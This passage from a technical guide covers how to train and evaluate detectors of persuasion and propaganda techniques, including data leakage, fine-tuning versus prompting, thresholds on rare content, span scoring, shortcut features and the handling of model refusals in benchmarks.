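The better detector, B, loses by 16 points. Labels from a third family of models would reduce the problem but might not remove it, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes. Only a test set with human labels would show that B is better. Model labels do less damage in the training data, because a human-labelled test set can still reveal what the detector learned from them.

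*Spontaneous Persuasion* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the judge and one of the five chatbots audited. Gemini may detect persuasion techniques more readily in its own phrasing, or it may mislabel that phrasing as neutral. Running a second judge from another developer on a few hundred of the same turns would show whether Gemini's results depend on which model labels them.

*CogManip* used GPT-4o both to play the user in every dialogue and to judge how well that user resisted manipulation. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance and concludes that stronger manipulation has more effect. But the judge gave both scores in the same answer, so listing many manipulative strategies may have made it more likely to rate the user as giving in. To separate the scores, one judge could score the chatbot's messages alone, and another could compare the user's first and last messages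 without seeing the chatbot's.

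## Training and testing detectors on the labels

Once a team has final labels, it can build a detector and measure how well it predicts them:

1. Split the texts into a training set, a development set for choosing settings, and a test set that nobody uses until the end. Keep everything from one article, thread or conversation in the same set.
2. Fine-tune a model (train an existing one further) on the training set, or write a prompt for a language model.
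3. Choose the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text, on the development set.
4. Run the detector on the test set and report precision, recall and F1 for each technique, with the number of examples behind each score.

### Keeping near-copies apart

If half the sentences of an article are in the training set and half in the test set, a detector can score well by recognising names and phrases from that article. Yu, Da San Martino and Nakov (2019), in *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News*, avoided this by keeping each of the 451 articles in the 2019 propaganda corpus in a single set, with 293 for training, 57 for development and 101 for testing.

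A leak between training and test data may have inflated a result on the Slavic-language corpus. Piskorski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short letter sequences to identify the technique in a marked span, without the surrounding text. Its F1 on repetition was 0.59 in both Bulgarian and Polish, although a reader usually needs the rest of the speech to notice a repetition. They tested it by cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn. Annotators mark every occurrence of a repeated phrase, so if the researchers assigned spans to the parts individually, the training data often contained the test phrase. Larger models tested on a separate set of sentences scored only 0.17 and 0.21 on repetition. Their task was harder because they also had to find the technique, but scores for loaded language fell much less between the two tests.

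Exact duplicates should be removed before the data is split into training and test sets, as Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025) did in *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*. Altered copies should be made after the split, because they are still nearly the same as the original sentences. *When Agents Persuade*, for example, enlarged its training data with copies made by swapping synonyms and by translating sentences into another language and back.

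### Fine-tuning or prompting

In the SlavicNLP 2025 shared task, Piskorski and colleagues gave teams 206 documents in five languages, mostly parliamentary debates. For each paragraph, a system had to decide whether it contained any of 25 persuasion techniques, and which ones. Eight teams submitted valid answers. The table gives the best score in each column, and the third column is calculated from the share of paragraphs with a technique.

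| Language | Any technique: best F1 | Any technique: F1 for always answering "yes" | Which technique: best micro F1 | Which technique: best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The organisers call it relatively simple to decide whether a paragraph contains a technique. The Slovene result supports that, but the Russian one doesn't. In Russian, 75% of the paragraphs contain a technique, and five of the eight listed systems did worse than a program that always answered "yes". The Croatian scores come from only 74 paragraphs.

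Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, prompted two small OpenAI models without training them. They divided the 25 techniques between two prompts to give the model fewer definitions at once. Their system had the best macro F1 in four of the five languages but came last on the yes-or-no question in four. Fine-tuned models led three of the five micro F1 rankings. This is roughly what one would expect, since the training data for fine-tuning contains many examples of loaded language and very few of false equivalence, whereas a prompt defines both.

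Sawiński and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on one model, GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked about each technique separately. With a prompt alone, the model found 78% of the labelled techniques, but only 15% of its flags were right. After fine-tuning, it found 26% of the techniques, and 38% of its flags were right. Fine-tuning raised micro F1 but lowered macro F1. A moderator with little time would probably prefer the fine-tuned version, while a researcher collecting rare examples would probably prefer the prompted one.

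Sawiński and colleagues also had the model examine its mistakes on the training data and rewrite the definitions. The average definition grew from 564 to 1,733 characters, and F1 improved for two of the three models they tried. They acknowledge that a definition rewritten to fit the labels can also reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for fine-tuning. The dataset contains about 48,000 Arabic and English texts, mostly news. Each has a yes-or-no propaganda label, labels for 23 techniques, marked spans and a written explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on all the tasks in both languages together.

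| System | Any propaganda, macro F1: Arabic | Any propaganda, macro F1: English |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | 0.380 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Best open model, prompted | 0.672 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.763 | 0.735 |

The best prompted open model differed by language. Llama 3.1 8B led in Arabic but scored 0.437 in English, close to the score from always giving the same answer, so a prompt that works in one language needs testing again in another. Fine-tuning has a similar limit, since Qwen did worse on Arabic after fine-tuning on English alone than it did without fine-tuning. Newer prompted models may have narrowed the gap with fine-tuned ones, but part of it will probably remain, because a fine-tuned model also learns how these annotators applied the definitions.

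### Thresholds and rarity

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Meguellati and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best on their English development set, but they kept the default of 0.5. The development articles averaged 20 marked techniques and the test articles 33, so a threshold tuned on the development set might not have suited the test set. Choosing a threshold is harder with prompted models. Sawiński and colleagues couldn't get a reliable confidence score from their prompted model, so they reduced false alarms by fine-tuning on two negative examples for every positive one.

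The change from a dataset to a real platform is usually far larger than the one from 20 techniques to 33. If *p* is the share of manipulative texts, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless texts that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

On SafePersuasion, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.795 and a false-alarm rate of 0.308. The table applies those rates to 10,000 texts. The last column instead uses a stricter, hypothetical detector with a recall of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01.

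| Manipulative texts | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Precision of the stricter detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38%, as in SafePersuasion | 3,042 | 1,902 | 61.5% | 97% |
| 10% | 795 | 2,772 | 22% | 85% |
| 2% | 159 | 3,018 | 5% | 51% |

At 2%, a moderator would read about 20 flagged comments to find one manipulative one, even though the detector's results in the paper looked respectable. This 5% rate may not hold on a particular site, because SafePersuasion's harmless comments are all attempts to persuade, and a detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on small talk.

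The stricter detector misses half the manipulative texts, but half the texts it flags are manipulative, so improving a detector for a rare problem mostly means lowering its false-alarm rate, *f*. Measuring *f* well also takes many harmless texts. Twelve false alarms among 1,165 harmless texts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 2% of texts are manipulative, the stricter detector's precision could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

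### Partial credit for spans

With exact matching, a detector that marks "drinking poison by summer" instead of "your children will be drinking poison by summer" scores nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore score the overlap. For a predicted span *s* and a labelled span *t*,

*C*(*s*, *t*, *h*) = (number of characters *s* and *t* share) / *h*

if the two have the same technique label, and 0 otherwise. Precision adds up *C* over all pairs with *h* set to the length of the predicted span, then divides by the number of predicted spans. Recall sets *h* to the length of the labelled span and divides by the number of labelled spans. The 2020 competition used the same scoring without the technique label for its span-finding task.

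The final labels of the water comment contain one span, the 47-character appeal to fear. Four detectors might score as follows:

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drinking poison by summer" as appeal to fear; "Sign now" as false urgency | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| The whole comment as appeal to fear | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Each of the eight words as a separate appeal to fear | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
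| The right 47 characters as loaded language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, precision is the average of 25/25 for the fear span and 0 for the urgency span, and recall is 25/47. A detector that marks the whole comment scores higher than this fairly careful one, and a detector that splits the span into single words scores higher still. If a detector marks the same words twice with the same label, recall counts them twice and can exceed 1, so a team needs to merge duplicates and overlaps before scoring. The team should also publish the average length and number of both predicted and labelled spans, because readers can't detect any of these problems from F1 alone.

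Span scores are low even with partial credit. In 2019, Yu and colleagues' best model reached an F1 of 0.23 for spans with technique labels. In 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues reached 0.42 in Arabic and 0.26 in English with models trained only for that task. In an earlier study, a prompted GPT-4 scored 0.12 on the same Arabic texts.

### Label-guided reasoning

Moderators and readers may want to know why a detector marked a passage. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* describes ReCoT, a method in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it marks any spans. The labels guide the reasoning without anyone having to write explanations by hand:

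1. The model writes reasoning and predicted spans for every training article.
2. For each article, it tries again with the reasoning for a few other articles as examples.
3. If the new spans match the human labels better, the new reasoning replaces the old and becomes slightly more likely to serve as an example for others.
4. After 25 rounds, a few pieces of the surviving reasoning go into the prompt for test articles.

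The researchers tested it on 1,266 Indian news articles with 3,922 spans, and on the English propaganda corpus from the 2020 competition. They used the overlap score above and a second span score based on the longest sequence shared by a predicted and a labelled span. The figures are averages over techniques, for the best setting of each method.

| Method | Indian news: common sequence | Indian news: overlap | English news: common sequence | English news: overlap |
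|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.412 | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
| ReCoT | 0.364 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Best other prompting method | 0.326 | 0.263 | 0.233 | 0.159 |

The paper treats the fine-tuned model as an upper bound and reports that ReCoT reaches 88% of that bound on the Indian articles. On the overlap score, however, ReCoT does much better than the fine-tuned model, so which method ranks higher depends on the score used. Part of the reversal may be because the common-sequence formula compares wording instead of position, so a span from the wrong part of an article can get some credit.

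ReCoT's lead over other prompts on the Indian articles is also less secure than it appears in the table. The researchers tried 15 settings with Mistral. Scores ranged from 0.319 to 0.364, and four were below the best rival prompt's 0.326. The Indian dataset has a training set and a test set but no development set, so the researchers probably chose the best setting using the test articles.

On the English corpus, ReCoT scored lower than the best competing method on both measures. The researchers attribute this to examples on unrelated topics, since the English corpus covers many events and the Indian one only two. That can't be the full explanation, because Mistral's scores rose from between 0.155 and 0.172 to between 0.185 and 0.224 when they used reasoning refined on the Indian articles, whose topics are even further from those of the English ones.

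The reasoning did become easier to follow. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading judged its clarity "good" in 15% of cases at the start and 67% after 25 rounds. But even clear reasoning written before an answer may not have produced that answer. One could test this by substituting reasoning from a different article and checking whether the marked spans change. ProBel's explanations have a related weakness. OpenAI's o1 wrote the reference versions after being given the correct labels, so they explain the annotators' decisions, and a detector can learn to imitate their style without basing its own decisions on such explanations.

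### Predicting safety directly or through techniques

A detector can classify a text as harmful or harmless directly, or it can first identify persuasion techniques and use them to classify the text. The second approach lets the user check which techniques were flagged, but false alarms add up. Suppose a team has 25 technique detectors, each of which wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. If their mistakes are independent and one flag is enough to classify a text as harmful, the system will flag about 40% of harmless texts (1 − 0.98²⁵).

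Training one model to both classify sentences and find spans avoids that rule. Yu and colleagues built a network that does both. When the network gives a sentence a very low probability of containing propaganda, it multiplies the span scores in that sentence by a number close to 0. Learning to find spans also improved sentence classification, raising F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. Recall rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while precision fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

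Kmainasi and colleagues found something similar, but they also found that training on spans alone weakened the yes-or-no score. Training on the yes-or-no question together with techniques kept that score intact. For English, they also tested each model on an older, smaller test set.

| Training data | New English test set | Older English test set |
|---|---|---|
| Older English data, yes-or-no labels | 0.582 | 0.641 |
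| Expanded English data, yes-or-no labels | 0.711 | 0.593 |
| Expanded data, all tasks, Arabic and English | 0.735 | 0.685 |

Adding data with only yes-or-no labels improved results on the new test set but worsened them on the old one. The model trained on all the data improved on both. Technique and span labels may have made it less dependent on patterns specific to one collection. But it was also trained on the Arabic texts, so the table doesn't show how much the labels and the texts each contributed.

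In both studies, a text counts as propaganda if it contains at least one technique, so training on either question is bound to help with the other. This may not hold for a safety label that people judged separately, because a fair warning and a manipulative one may use the same technique. Kong and colleagues tested safety and technique as separate tasks, and we found no published comparison of training with and without technique labels on an independent safety label. ChatbotManip has the labels needed for this comparison, since its annotators rated manipulation in general as well as each technique. A fair test would train one model on the general rating alone and another on both, then compare their false alarms on conversations that contain a technique but that annotators didn't consider manipulative.

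### From news to Facebook ads

Meguellati and colleagues tested a detector trained on news on advertisements from the 2022 Australian election. A political scientist had labelled 658 ad sentences for the five most common techniques, and the team reduced the labels to "persuasive" (368) or "neutral" (290). They trained one XLNet model on news and another on 493 of the ad sentences, then tested both on the other 165.

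| Detector | Accuracy on the ads |
|---|---|
| Always "persuasive" | 56% |
| XLNet trained on news | 59% |
| Simple word-based classifier trained on ads | 76% |
| XLNet trained on ads | 82% |

The news-trained model got about six more sentences right than giving every sentence the same label would have. A few hundred sentences from the right source helped more than a better model did, and a team could label that many in a few days at most.

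The drop of 23 points probably overstates the effect of moving to Facebook. The news labels cover 23 techniques and the ad labels only five, so a sentence with a slippery slope would be labelled persuasive in the news data and neutral in the ad data. The news data was also machine-translated from French. The researchers split the ads by sentence, and campaigns often run several versions of one ad. If near-identical sentences ended up in both the training and test sets, the 82% is somewhat too high.

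The retrained model still erred towards "persuasive". It tended to mistake politeness and talk of the future for persuasion, though it also missed persuasion in questions and long sentences. Meguellati and colleagues used it to label the rest of their 56,958 ads and classed 46% as highly persuasive. Because of the model's bias, that share is probably too high as well, and it would have been worth correcting it for the model's error rates.

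### Is AI-written persuasion harder to detect?

Detector performance depends on the prompt, according to Modzelewski and colleagues, who built the Persuaficial benchmark. Results also vary widely between detectors and sources, which the averages in the section on collecting text don't show. The table gives F1 for four prompted detectors on news and on Reddit arguments from r/ChangeMyView. Half the texts in each test are persuasive, so a detector that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.667.

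| Detector | News: human | News: AI, subtle | News: AI, from a summary | Reddit: human | Reddit: AI, subtle | Reddit: AI, from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.403 | 0.896 | 0.623 | 0.491 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 0.652 | 0.554 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.645 | 0.856 | 0.664 | 0.633 | 0.684 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.652 | 0.812 | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.677 |

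On the human-written Reddit texts, no detector did better than always giving the same answer. The small drops in performance on these texts don't show that detectors cope well with subtle persuasion, because their performance was already too poor to fall much.

On news, GPT-4.1 Mini's score falls sharply, from 0.740 to 0.403. The researchers generated only persuasive texts and kept the original human-written ones as the harmless half, so the false alarms should be the same in every column. The whole change therefore comes from recall, which must have dropped by more than half. Subtle rewrites that were no longer persuasive would explain only a small part of the drop. In the human check of 400 texts, only about nine failed on persuasion or on following the instruction, and that is too few to explain the rest even if all nine were subtle rewrites.

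When the harmless half is human-written, a detector could do very well on the texts written from summaries just by labelling any fluent AI-written prose as persuasion. The benchmark needs neutral AI-written texts to rule this out, and *When Agents Persuade* is useful for that.

### Measuring propaganda in chatbot output

*When Agents Persuade* applied detectors trained on human-written propaganda to articles by three language models. One detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, classifies whole articles as propaganda or not, and had an F1 of 0.98 on its test articles. Six others each detect one technique in single sentences, with an average F1 of 0.82. The researchers took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked each model to write articles based on them, in both a propaganda style and a neutral style.

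| Model | Propaganda requested: flagged | Neutral article requested: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

The detector's score of 0.98 may partly reflect differences between the collections its articles came from. Of the 485 propaganda articles in its data, 350 came from the 2019 corpus, while 346 of the 359 other articles came from a second collection. A program that classified articles only by collection would have an F1 of 0.83. The detector scored higher, and its classifications of 200 Llama articles agreed closely with those of three experts (kappa of 0.86 to 0.97), so it had learned much more than how to tell the collections apart.

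That agreement also suggests that some of the flags on "neutral" articles were correct, since a model doesn't always write neutrally when asked to. But a developer who treated the 14.4% as a false-alarm rate would expect about 143 wrong flags when monitoring 1,000 Llama articles, ten of them propaganda. The rate also differs between models, so comparing them requires the separate corrections described in the previous section.

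The detectors for persuasion techniques often reacted to keywords. The flag-waving detector marked "praying for our state following the earthquake", and the loaded-language detector marked a report that sugar prices were "languishing". The doubt detector mostly picked out questions, and its labels matched the experts' so poorly that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

They then used the detectors to help reduce the propaganda that language models write. A system instruction not to write propaganda had failed, as the detectors still flagged 99% of GPT-4o's articles. So they built pairs of articles on the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic, and fine-tuned Llama in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the neutral article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)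 combines the two in one step. They tested each version by asking it to write propaganda about 250 new claims.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The article detector had also sorted the news articles behind the training pairs, so Llama might have learned to avoid the techniques this detector catches and to persuade in other ways. A blind check gives evidence against that, at least for plain propaganda. One annotator judged 49 of 50 ORPO articles to be free of it, and another judged all 50 to be free of it. The remaining 1.8 techniques per article are about as many as the detectors found in neutral articles (1.2 to 2.6), and some of those detections are presumably keyword errors. The blind check doesn't cover subtle persuasion, which Persuaficial's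 detectors often missed.

### Shortcuts

A detector takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that merely correlates with the label, such as the source collection above or the topic, as in the earlier example of comments about water and parking. In the Slavic corpus, appeals to values are more common in debates about abortion, and appeals to fear in debates about hate speech. The Polish classifier's F1 of 0.61 on appeals to values may therefore be partly due to the vocabulary of the abortion debates, which make up a quarter of the Polish documents.

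To train its model for the SlavicNLP competition, the team FactUE had GPT-4 rewrite texts in a neutral style with the same content, so that the model had to tell persuasion from subject matter. Piskorski and colleagues think this probably gave the team its advantage on the yes-or-no question. The advantage was small, since the researchers' own baseline tied with FactUE in Bulgarian and Polish and scored 0.02 lower in Croatian.

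Detectors can also use a text's length to guess its label, though length doesn't seem to explain the Persuaficial results. The texts written from summaries were the easiest to detect and the shortest, at 65 words on average. The subtle rewrites were the hardest to detect and averaged 81 words, compared with 72 for the human originals.

A quick check is to train a classifier on only length, topic and source. If it scores nearly as well as the detector, the detector's score is weak evidence that it recognises persuasion. Models also tend to confuse swear words with manipulation, so a team can separately report the false-alarm rate for harmless texts that contain them.

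### Refusals and wrong labels

Language models sometimes refuse to label a harmful text, and excluding those texts inflates the score. If a detector refuses to label 10 of 100 manipulative texts and finds 72 of the other 90, its recall is 0.80 when the refusals are excluded and 0.72 when they are counted as misses. The lower figure is more relevant to a platform, where the 10 refused texts would go unflagged.

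Refusals also distort studies of generated text. *When Agents Persuade* measured only models that complied, because GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write propaganda for it. Its propaganda rates of 77% to 99% therefore don't describe chatbots of that generation in general. Someone comparing models should divide the number of propaganda texts by the total number of requests, including refused ones. A model that refuses 95 of 100 requests and writes propaganda for the other five would then have a rate of 5%, whereas leaving out refusals would give 100%.

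Wrong labels also limit the score that an accurate detector can get. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test texts contain false urgency, but the annotators noticed only 30. A perfect detector flags all 50 and gets a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, while a detector that misses the same 20 texts as the annotators scores 1 on both. This is a realistic worry because missed labels were the most common error in the meme project described earlier. An expert can estimate how many apparent false alarms are the annotators' misses by reviewing a sample of them mixed with unflagged texts, without knowing which texts the detector flagged.

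However, label errors don't explain every low score. On 20 of the Indian news articles, chosen partly because they were difficult, pairs of annotators matched each other's spans with an average F1 of 0.63. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.41 on the test articles. That score was calculated slightly differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that detectors could improve a good deal before the quality of the labels limits their scores.
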